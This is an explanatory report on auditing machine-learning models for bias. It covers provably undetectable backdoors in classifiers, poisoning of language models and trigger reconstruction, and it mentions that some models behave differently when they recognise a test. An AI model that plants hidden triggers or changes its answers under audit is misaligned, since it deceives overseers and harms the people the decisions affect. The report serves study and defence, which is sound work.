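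The auditor's difficulty comes largely from the obfuscation. Goldwasser and colleagues had already considered obfuscation and concluded that its guarantees were too weak to hide a backdoor among ordinary models. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that in the 2024 results the models without backdoors must also contain obfuscated programs, and that this form of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. A bank could also protect itself by refusing to buy an obfuscated model.

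### Hiding a backdoor in a downloaded image classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic setting in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Many developers download trained models from public collections such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. The attacker takes an honestly trained image classifier and alters some of the weights in its last, fully connected layers. Adding a faint pattern to a picture then makes the model choose a category that the attacker picked in advance.

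"Looks honest" is hard to define for a downloaded model. The cosine network's honest weights come from a known bell curve, but a downloaded model has one fixed set of weights, and no formula describes the other sets that honest training might have produced. The researchers therefore compare the backdoored model with a reference model, which they make by adding random noise to some of the original model's weights. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus the hidden signal.

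They prove that telling the backdoored model from the reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a secret direction that involves only a few of its many coordinates. They also show that the reference is harmless if the original model decides nearly all cases by a clear margin and the noise is small compared with that margin. Any efficient detector that flagged the backdoored model would then flag harmless noisy models almost as often.

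The proof does not involve comparing the backdoored model with the original. Someone with a trusted copy of the original file would see at once that the weights had changed, though not whether the change was harmless. A platform could also reject every model with unexplained noise in its weights, if it could recognise the noise.

The researchers tested three kinds of network on three sets of images, with ten random seeds for each combination. The table gives average percentages. "Trigger success" is the share of marked images that the model put in the attacker's category.

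| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Reference accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
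| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The headline success rate of more than 93% holds only for CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Some of the success is not due to the backdoor, because the pattern alone sometimes pushes a clean model toward the attacker's category, as it did for 28.6% of pictures with the ConvNet on house numbers. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the averages in the nine settings range from 0.2 to 9.1.

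They also ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference models in each setting. The average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, or 0.12 overall. The researchers call this close to random guessing, but random guessing could score just as high. They count a difference in either direction as an advantage, so with only ten models of each kind, chance differences raise the average score above zero. A detector that flagged models at random 30% of the time would score about 0.16 on average.

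But accuracy, which the table also reports, is a much better detector. The reference ResNet-18 models scored 94.3% on house numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones scored 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, flagging every model below 93.4% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the reference models. This gives an advantage of about 0.94, and any efficient auditor with labelled pictures could run the test.

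The experiment does not refute the theorem, which shows only that every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow wider. The proof does not establish how wide the layers must be before that advantage is small. In at least some of the networks tested, the layers were evidently too narrow for the guarantee to apply.

The accuracy test may not help someone who downloads a model, because an uploader can advertise 85% accuracy and provide a model that achieves it. The attacker could also raise the backdoored model's accuracy by training it a little more. One pass over a small set of clean pictures raised the CIFAR-10 ConvNet from 74.1% to 79.1% and left the backdoor working, though the proof does not cover the retrained weights. The vision transformers are more worrying because they lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

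### Undetectable even with unlimited computing

All the guarantees so far would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying mathematical problem. Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoors that would stay undetectable even then. These backdoors are statistically undetectable, meaning that the distribution of models, including every weight, is nearly the same with the backdoor as without it. As a result, no test can do much better than guessing whether a model has the backdoor, however long the test runs.

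The result covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into a smaller set of $m$ numbers, and training must not change this matrix. There can be any number of later layers, but they must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. The dishonest developer again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated.

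The key is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the input. Adding it to any input barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers keep the difference small. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one pair of different inputs with outputs nearly as close, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a key by trying every possibility, but this would not prove that someone had planted it, because honestly generated random matrices almost always have such keys too.

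Because honest and backdoored models are only nearly the same, a test can do slightly better than chance. For a first layer that compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, the best possible advantage is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, and adding up the squares of all the layer's weights comes close to it. Suppose the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100. The sum averages 1,000,000 in honest models, with a standard deviation of about 1,414, and about 999,900 in backdoored models. An auditor who used the midpoint as a cut-off would be right about 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even with 1,000 models from the same firm, all backdoored independently, the combined total would be only about 2.2 standard deviations below the total expected from honest models.

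Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem is the strongest of the group on undetectability, but their backdoor would be useless to Snoogle, which needs two similar applications to get opposite decisions. The backdoor makes two different inputs give almost the same output, so a refused customer who added the key to an application would get nearly the same score and another refusal. Bogdanov and colleagues are concerned with systems in which a false match does harm. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove who trained a model.

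### Why a standing bias cannot hide this way

Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 past applications with known outcomes, runs them through a loan model, and fails the model if the equal-opportunity gap exceeds two percentage points. This test, $T$, is an efficient program that examines a model and gives one of two answers. It is therefore one of the programs $A$ in the definition. If the backdoor is undetectable, then

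$$\bigl|\Pr[\tilde h \text{ fails } T]-\Pr[h \text{ fails } T]\bigr|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that the theorem allows.

Suppose Snoogle also tries to make its model unfair to women on ordinary applications, and that honestly trained models fail a fairness test 5% of the time while Snoogle's fail it 95% of the time. The test then tells the two apart with an advantage of 0.90, so Snoogle cannot add this bias and keep the guarantee that its model is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. If honest training gives accurate models, the backdoored ones must be accurate too, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

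The argument applies to any group the auditor can identify and find in the data, such as women, part-time workers or women who work part-time. It also applies to test cases the auditor makes up. The theorems therefore show that triggered bias can be hidden, but not that standing bias can.

The backdoored model can still be unfair, because the argument compares it with honestly trained models, which can have gaps themselves. If honest training produces gaps that average 6 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, Snoogle's models will have gaps with a similar average and spread. The bank can measure the gap whether or not the model is backdoored.

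The size of $\varepsilon$ also matters. It is negligible for the signature backdoor, but the statistical result allows a value such as 0.1. With that value, if honest models passed the fairness test 95% of the time, backdoored ones could pass as little as 85% of the time. The image classifiers that lost up to 9 points of accuracy could have lost more for some groups than for others, though anyone testing them on ordinary pictures could detect this.

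The argument is also of little use for groups that the auditor can't name. A dishonest firm could use a secret code to scramble each applicant's date of birth and postcode into a number, and make more mistakes about people whose number was odd. With a good enough code, nobody without it could pick those people out, even if they were half of all applicants. They could have nothing in common that an auditor would recognise. But if the group contained noticeably more women than men, the ordinary comparison of women and men would start to show a gap.

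The same inequality makes it impossible to certify that a model has no trigger. Suppose an efficient test passes models without triggers, and an ideal training method produces only such models. If that method can be backdoored undetectably, the test must pass the backdoored models almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a significant obstacle to certifying that small changes cannot fool a model. For the models these theorems cover, an auditor can support the gap claim by testing, but not the no-trigger claim by examining the finished model.

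### How a trigger can still discriminate between groups

A bank may pass every fairness test on its held-out data and still treat women worse, if somebody puts the trigger on only some people's applications. In the earlier table of invented figures, the bank approves 550 of 1,000 men. If Snoogle sells its service to 100 of the 450 refused men, the approval rate for men rises from 55% to 65%. A test on the original applications would still show 55%.

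If 100 men in every 1,000 bought the trigger, the bank's records of its actual decisions would show the change, because triggered applications would no longer be rare among them. If only five did, the rate would rise by half a percentage point, which is easily mistaken for chance.

The applicants need not know about the trigger. Since the key can also turn approvals into refusals, a dishonest employee who controls the bank's online form could add the mark to applications from creditworthy women. The model would refuse them, although it treats men and women alike on unmarked applications. An auditor who typed in fresh copies of those women's details would find nothing wrong. An auditor who replayed the applications exactly as they reached the model would get the same refusals and could measure the gap between men and women, even without understanding its cause.

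### Do the theorems cover modern language models?

A company can hide this kind of bias in a language model if the auditor sees only the model's answers. A language model that reads a loan application and answers "approve" or "refuse" is a classifier, and the signature theorem applies to any classifier whose inputs are long enough. If the company runs the model on its own computers, ordinary software could check each application for a signature before it reaches the model, instead of the network doing so. The auditor could not detect this check from the answers alone.

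With weight access, each result has a condition that ordinary language models do not meet.

| Result | Models covered | Why ordinary language models fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of fixed random features | They have many layers, and training changes them |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Developers do not normally obfuscate them this way |
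| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained classifiers that end in fully connected layers | The attack needs a trigger that works on text, which nobody has shown |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Training normally changes the first layer |

The gap is smallest for the attack on image classifiers, because it starts from a normally trained model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their proof of undetectability does not depend on the task, but they leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language and speech. An attacker can shift thousands of pixel values by small amounts until the network's internal signal is strong enough, but can't change a word by a small amount.

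An auditor with the weights may still miss some backdoors in a language model. An attacker can plant a trigger with 250 poisoned documents, as described earlier, although there is no proof that this attack leaves no trace. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by poisoning the data would generally fail to meet their definition, because existing methods look for the statistical traces of poisoned examples inside a network.

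## What testing a model's outputs can establish

An auditor with access to a model's outputs can measure its standing bias even if the model contains an undetectable trigger. How much the measurement establishes depends on how many cases the auditor tests and where they came from. With a language model, it also depends on how the auditor words the question.

### How many cases it takes to measure a gap

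Suppose an auditor runs $n$ men and $n$ women through a loan model and compares their approval rates. A second random sample of the same size would give slightly different rates. If the true rate in a group is $p$, the measured rate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The variances of two independent samples add up, so in 95% of samples the measured gap is within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

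of the true gap. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals 0.25. A margin of two percentage points then requires

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}=0.02,\qquad n=0.5\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 4{,}802.$$

For a margin of two percentage points, the auditor needs about 4,800 men and 4,800 women if approval rates are near one half, or 1,729 of each if the model approves about 90% of both groups. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so a one-point margin at rates near one half takes about 19,200 per group.

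An equal-opportunity test needs more applicants, because it counts only those who would repay. In the earlier table of invented figures, 50% of the men and 70% of the women would repay. Finding 4,800 repayers of each gender would take about 9,600 men and 6,900 women, and the bank would have to know how all their loans turned out.

Adding more men cannot make up for a shortage of women. Even with an unlimited number of men, the auditor would need about 2,400 women for a two-point margin. A bank with only 1,000 women among its applicants cannot get the margin below 3.1 points.

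A bank that has promised a gap of under two points needs a margin of error smaller than two points. If it measures a gap of 1.2 points with a margin of 2, the true gap could be as large as 3.2. To support the promise with that measurement, it needs a margin of 0.8 points, which takes about 30,000 people per group.

Some auditors instead use a significance test to check whether a gap is too large to be due to chance. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2024), Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin applied such tests to models trained on a database of retail borrowers. The tests detected unfairness when the models used gender directly. Most models without gender as an input passed, but some of the more flexible ones still failed.

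Passing means little if the sample is small. With 200 men and 200 women and approval rates near one half, the margin of error is 9.8 points, and a model with a true gap of 5 points would pass about five times in six. A lender could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer people, so the size of the margin matters more than whether the model passed.

### When the tests find no failures

An auditor can also submit the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and count it as a failure if the decision changes. Suppose a share $p$ of applications would fail. The chance that $n$ random ones all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of going unnoticed satisfies

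$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 random applications all pass, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fail. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Medical researchers use the $3/n$ bound, known as the "rule of three", for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients and warns that seeing no side effects does not prove there are none.

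Running three million applications through an ordinary loan model may take less than an hour. Finding three million realistic applications is harder, because few banks have that many applicants. The auditor could invent them, but the bound would then apply to the invented applications and not to the bank's customers.

Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures. Suppose the auditor drew three million forms at random from the 10<sup>20</sup> possible ones in the earlier example, and all of them passed. Up to 10<sup>14</sup> forms could still fail. Someone who knows a trigger can choose a failing form deliberately. The proofs about undetectable backdoors show that a trigger can be too rare for any practical number of random tests to find.

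Paired tests are much better at measuring how far the gender entry itself moves the approval rate. Each pair contributes a difference of −1, 0 or 1. If changing the entry flips at most 5% of decisions, the variance of that difference is at most 0.05, and a margin of error of two percentage points requires only $0.05\times(1.96/0.02)^2\approx 480$ applications, each submitted twice. But paired tests miss the effect of anything that tends to accompany gender, such as part-time work, so a model that ignored the gender entry and refused all part-time workers would pass.

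### Smaller groups multiply the cost

A model can treat men and women alike on average and still treat older women from one ethnic group badly. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the auditor needs 4,800 people in each, the total is at least 192,000. If the smallest group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a random sample would need about 960,000 people to include 4,800 from that group. Each further yes-or-no characteristic, such as disability, doubles the number of groups.

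The number of comparisons grows even faster. Forty groups form 780 pairs, and if the auditor computes a 95% confidence interval for each pair, about 39 of the intervals will miss the true gap. To be 95% confident in all 780 at once, the auditor can replace the multiplier 1.96 with about 4.0, a standard correction for multiple comparisons. This raises the required sample to about 20,000 people per group, or 800,000 altogether.

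Most auditors will have to choose which groups to examine closely and accept wide margins of error for the rest. They should choose before seeing the results. Otherwise they may report the few groups that happened to look worst, or a developer may report those that happened to look best.

### Which people and which model

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in drawing a sample from the population tested. In the Boston mortgage experiment, the gap was more than three times as large in another part of the city. A larger sample from the first area would have measured the gap there more precisely, but it would not have revealed the larger gap elsewhere.

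The result also applies only to the model tested, at the approval threshold used. Hurlin and colleagues found that measured fairness depends strongly on hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and they call this an important source of operational risk for lenders. A bank that changes those settings after an audit is therefore using a model that the audit did not test. Retraining can change the gap even when the settings stay the same, as the experiments with different seeds showed.

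### Equivalent questions, different answers

A conventional loan model receives the same fields in the same format every time, but a language model receives text, so the wording of a question can affect the answer.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. They asked eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with 200 statements expressing stereotypes about characteristics such as gender, religion and disability. They worded each question in five equivalent ways and set the models to give their most likely answer. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once.

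Some of those changes had nothing to do with wording. When the researchers asked the identical question three times for 320 of the combinations, 6.3% of the answers changed. With three different wordings, 10.5% changed on average. The difference of about 4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5) is a better estimate of the effect of rewording.

Wording substantially affected the overall scores, which were the share of statements each model endorsed. Between the best and worst wordings, the score varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and by 14 points for Llama 3 70B, so someone could have made Llama look less biased by choosing a favorable wording. The ranking of the models was steadier, and GPT-OSS 20B endorsed the fewest stereotypes under every wording.

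The ranking changed more when Gan and colleagues presented the same 200 statements in four different formats, modelled on existing bias tests. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 9 swapped places at least once. Some of these models had nearly equal scores, but for 5 of the pairs the statistical evidence supported opposite rankings under different formats. A company trying to choose the less biased of two models could therefore get a different answer depending on the test it used.

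Other studies differ on how much rewording changes measured bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that a minimal edit changed the measured gender bias of Vicuna-13B, an older open model, by nearly 60%. The edit affected both the pronouns the model chose and the probabilities behind those choices. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found much smaller changes on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social groups. On questions about disability that contained enough information to answer, replacing words with synonyms lowered the bias score by 0.06, while changing prepositions raised it by 0.02. Combining all kinds of paraphrase hid such differences.

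The direction of a bias may be more stable than its size. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas and then asked what they would decide if one of the people involved belonged to a particular group. This information turned decisions against the person much more often than in their favour. When the test was repeated on 20 dilemmas with alternative wordings, the size of the difference varied but the pattern remained. Twenty dilemmas are not many, but the result fits the fairly stable rankings in *BiAxisBias*.

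### The order of options and documents

Language models can also favour an option because of its position. Suppose a model that chooses between two candidates always picks the first one listed. An auditor who always lists the man first will conclude that the model always favours men. If the auditor asks each question twice, once with the names in each order, the preference for the first position cancels out and the measured gender gap is zero.

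Averaging over both orders gives the right answer about gender but hides that every decision still depends on the arbitrary order in which candidates are listed. If the company's software orders candidates in a way related to gender, the model will discriminate in practice. The auditor should therefore report how often the answer changes with the order, as well as the average.

The order of longer material matters too. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small language models the same question with its supporting material in eight random orders, then measured what share of the eight answers agreed with the most common one. For Llama 3.2 3B, that share averaged 81% on questions about retrieved documents and 57% on school mathematics. These tests measured consistency and accuracy, not the treatment of social groups, and larger models may do better. But a bank whose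 model reads payslips, references and account statements should check whether their order affects the decision.

Greater consistency is not necessarily an improvement. When Chu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on all eight orders of each example, its consistency on mathematics rose by 2 points, but its accuracy fell from 23% to 14%. A model could also become more consistent by refusing the same group every time.

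### Judging one person or choosing between two

The largest differences come from changing what the model has to decide. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts existing bias tests into two forms. In the isolated form, the question is about one person, as in "Should the school hire Mary?" In the comparative form, the model must choose between Mary and James. The questions contain no information that would justify preferring either person.

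The main experiments covered ten publicly available models with 14 billion to 120 billion parameters. The researchers ran each prompt 25 times and presented every comparison in both orders. They calculated a parity gap, which is 0 if the model treats the two groups alike and 1 or −1 if it always favours the same one. The table shows the results for gender on a test that offers people some advantage, such as a job.

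| Model | Parity gap, one person at a time | Parity gap, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek's 70B version of Llama | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The isolated figures give only the size of the gap. In the comparisons, all five models favoured women. Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women the same when it considered them separately, but chose the woman nearly nine times in ten when it compared them. An auditor who used only the isolated form would have missed this bias.

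The pattern was common but had exceptions. On a test asking who was more likely to have made an offensive statement, models leaned more strongly toward white people in the isolated form than in the comparative one. When the question contained enough information to identify a correct answer, the difference between the two forms was no longer statistically significant.

Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret the comparisons as revealing a latent prejudice that isolated questions miss. But forced choices can also exaggerate a weak preference. A model may rate both Mary and James as suitable when each is assessed separately, but when it has to choose one, even a slight leaning may determine the choice every time. The more relevant test depends on how the model is used. A bank that uses a model to judge each application separately should test it with isolated questions, while an employer that uses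 one to rank a shortlist should test comparisons, because a slight leaning can decide who gets the job.

When the models could decline by choosing a neutral option, they made fewer choices, but those choices were still heavily skewed. Telling them to answer at random did not produce an even split. Asking them to reason step by step had little effect on the bias in the isolated form and increased it in comparisons.

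Marcuzzi and colleagues warn that a model may often give neutral answers out of a defensive habit rather than because it is unbiased. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an auditor should include questions like those the model receives in ordinary use.

### Testing over many wordings

An auditor can treat wording as something to sample, in the same way as applicants. Suppose a model's bias score varies between wordings with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and individual answers vary around each wording's average with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. With $k$ random wordings and $n$ answers in total, the standard error of the average score is roughly

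$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n}}.$$

Collecting more answers reduces only the second term. If the auditor uses a single wording, the first term stays the same no matter how many cases are tested. The figures below use a $\sigma_w$ of 5 points and a $\sigma_a$ of 50 points, the latter being about the maximum for yes-or-no answers.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Total answers | Standard error |
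|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5.0 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

A thousand answers spread over 25 wordings are far more informative than a hundred thousand answers to a single wording. Gan and colleagues confirmed this with real responses. They collected answers to 360 prompt templates that varied in wording, task, tone and the role the model was asked to play. They treated a model's average over all the templates as the reference, then simulated 10,000 audits with 200 answers per model. The average error was 10.63 points when audits used one template and 1.86 points when they drew statements and templates at random. Balancing the kinds of template reduced the error only slightly further, to 1.75 points.

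The 10.63 points overstate what an auditor would lose by using a single paraphrase, because the templates differed in much more than phrasing. The reference is also an average over templates that the researchers chose themselves rather than took from records of how people use the models, so it may not describe any real group of users.

A good test should match how the model is actually used. If a bank always places an application in the same fixed prompt, the auditor should test that exact prompt and repeat the test if the bank edits the prompt. If customers write their own questions, the auditor should draw wordings at random from real conversations, or write a varied set if none are available, and settle on the wordings before seeing any results.

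The auditor should use each wording for both groups, so that the effect of the wording isn't mistaken for the effect of the group. A pair of names chosen to differ in gender, such as Mary and James, may also suggest different ages or social backgrounds, and a model may respond to those. Using many names for each group helps to average out these other differences.

When calculating the margin of error, the auditor should resample the wordings and names as well as the cases. The auditor should also report the spread between wordings, because an average gap of 1 point could mean about 1 point under every wording, or 10 points under a tenth of them and none under the rest. In the second case, the average understates the gap for customers who use one of the affected wordings.

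### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Auditors of systems in real use have to work with whatever data and access the operator provides. One of the most detailed audits examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Each year, investigators looked into the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores, sometimes searching their homes.

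Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the materials for its test. It asked governments across Europe for similar systems, and only Rotterdam handed over its trained model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. It sent charts summarising the data instead, but had accidentally left the individual records in the charts' source code, where the journalists found them.

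The journalists ran two kinds of test for each of the 315 variables. For gender, they first compared the scores of the actual men and women in the data. Then they made two copies of all the records, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores again. A difference in the first test can reflect anything that tends to accompany gender, while a difference in the second reflects only the gender entry.

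The two tests gave different results for parents. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at nearly 1.7 times the rate expected from their numbers. When the journalists changed only the entry for children, giving everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents have in common, such as a history of relationships.

Women's scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but changing only the gender entry from male to female raised scores by almost 0.02. The gap in the real data was smaller because other characteristics associated with being a woman partly offset the penalty. When the top tenth of scores counted as high risk, the model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men.

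Changing several characteristics at once had a much stronger effect. When the journalists changed all the language entries together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. They then gave everyone in one copy of the data the profile of a migrant mother and everyone in another the profile of a single Dutch man. The model flagged people in the first copy more than five times as often. Testing each variable separately would have missed the size of this difference. But 315 variables allow far too many combinations to test them all, so the journalists chose which to test using the single-variable results and interviews with welfare recipients.

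These results establish that the model gave different scores to people who differed only in such characteristics. They do not show whether it was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the city withheld the records of who had broken the rules. The journalists could therefore measure demographic parity but not equal opportunity or average odds.

The data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, but a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was the most important variable in the model, so the city was scoring young people on very little evidence. Some of the altered records may have described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on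 artificial data and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and the journalists tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of that version's variables had also been in the 2017–2018 version, so similar bias in earlier years is plausible but unproven. The city accepted the general findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. The city's code included a check for differences between groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the check.

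### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of testing. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The audit compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is that group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

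The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. If the two loan models in the table of invented figures were hiring tools, model 1 would get a perfect ratio, while model 2, which has no equal-opportunity gap, would fall just short of 0.8. Employers, like banks, usually can't calculate the other measures because they don't learn how the people they rejected would have done.

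For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose half the men score 90, half the women score 60 and everybody else scores 40. The impact ratio is 1 because half of each group is above the median, but an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 will interview no women.

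In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

Many of the reported ratios are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. The gap is 10 percentage points, but with so few people its 95% margin of error is almost 14 points, so chance could explain all of it. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and many audits therefore include no results for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

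Missing demographic data adds to the uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 100 of 200 women, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. The reported ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1. If all the unknown applicants were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.33, if it selected them all.

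Under this deliberately extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

Some audits did not measure the tool's effect on real applicants. The law allows artificial test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of each group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 whatever the tool does.

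Audits based on real data could still provide little information about a particular employer, because auditors may pool data from several companies that use the same tool. These companies may set different cutoffs and attract different applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

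Nobody knows how many employers comply. The city keeps no public list of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An earlier search, *Null Compliance* (2024), found just 13 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law, decided it didn't apply, or didn't use such a tool.

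Enforcement has found few violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency that enforces the law had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

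According to DLA Piper, the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would let inspectors see how a tool responds instead of relying on a published table. But an operator who recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from other queries, so inspectors would learn more by running their own copy of the model, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's.

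## What examining a model's weights and activations can establish

Besides submitting applications and counting approvals, an auditor who has a loan model's weights can compute how each entry on the form changes the score and record the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes an application. This could reveal a bias that never shows up on ordinary applications. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient method, even with this access, but most known attacks have no such proof, and accidental biases aren't designed to escape detection.

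### Reconstructing a trigger

One way to look for a trigger is to try to rebuild it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this using the shortcut that a backdoor creates. If a small sticker makes an image classifier call any picture a cat, changing a few pixels is enough to make it label every picture "cat", while making it label every picture "dog" takes a much larger change.

The method takes one category $t$ at a time and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put images of every other kind into $t$:

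$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\bigl(t,\ f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta)\bigr)+\lambda\,|m|.$$

The mask $m$ holds a number for each pixel, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully covered), and $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours. The first term is the model's loss on the patched images with $t$ as the right answer, so lowering it makes the patch work better. The second term is the size of the patch multiplied by $\lambda$, which the program adjusts so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

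After repeating this for every category, the auditor checks whether any patch is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues compute an index for each patch by taking the distance between its size and the median size, then dividing by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. They flag a category if its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

They tried the method on six backdoored image classifiers. All six had an index above 3, and clean versions of the same models stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, however, the method also flagged categories that nobody had tampered with, 23 in a network that recognises 1,283 faces and one in another face recogniser. The search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces, or 1.3 hours in a version that dropped unpromising categories early. It could take up to 17 days for the largest models.

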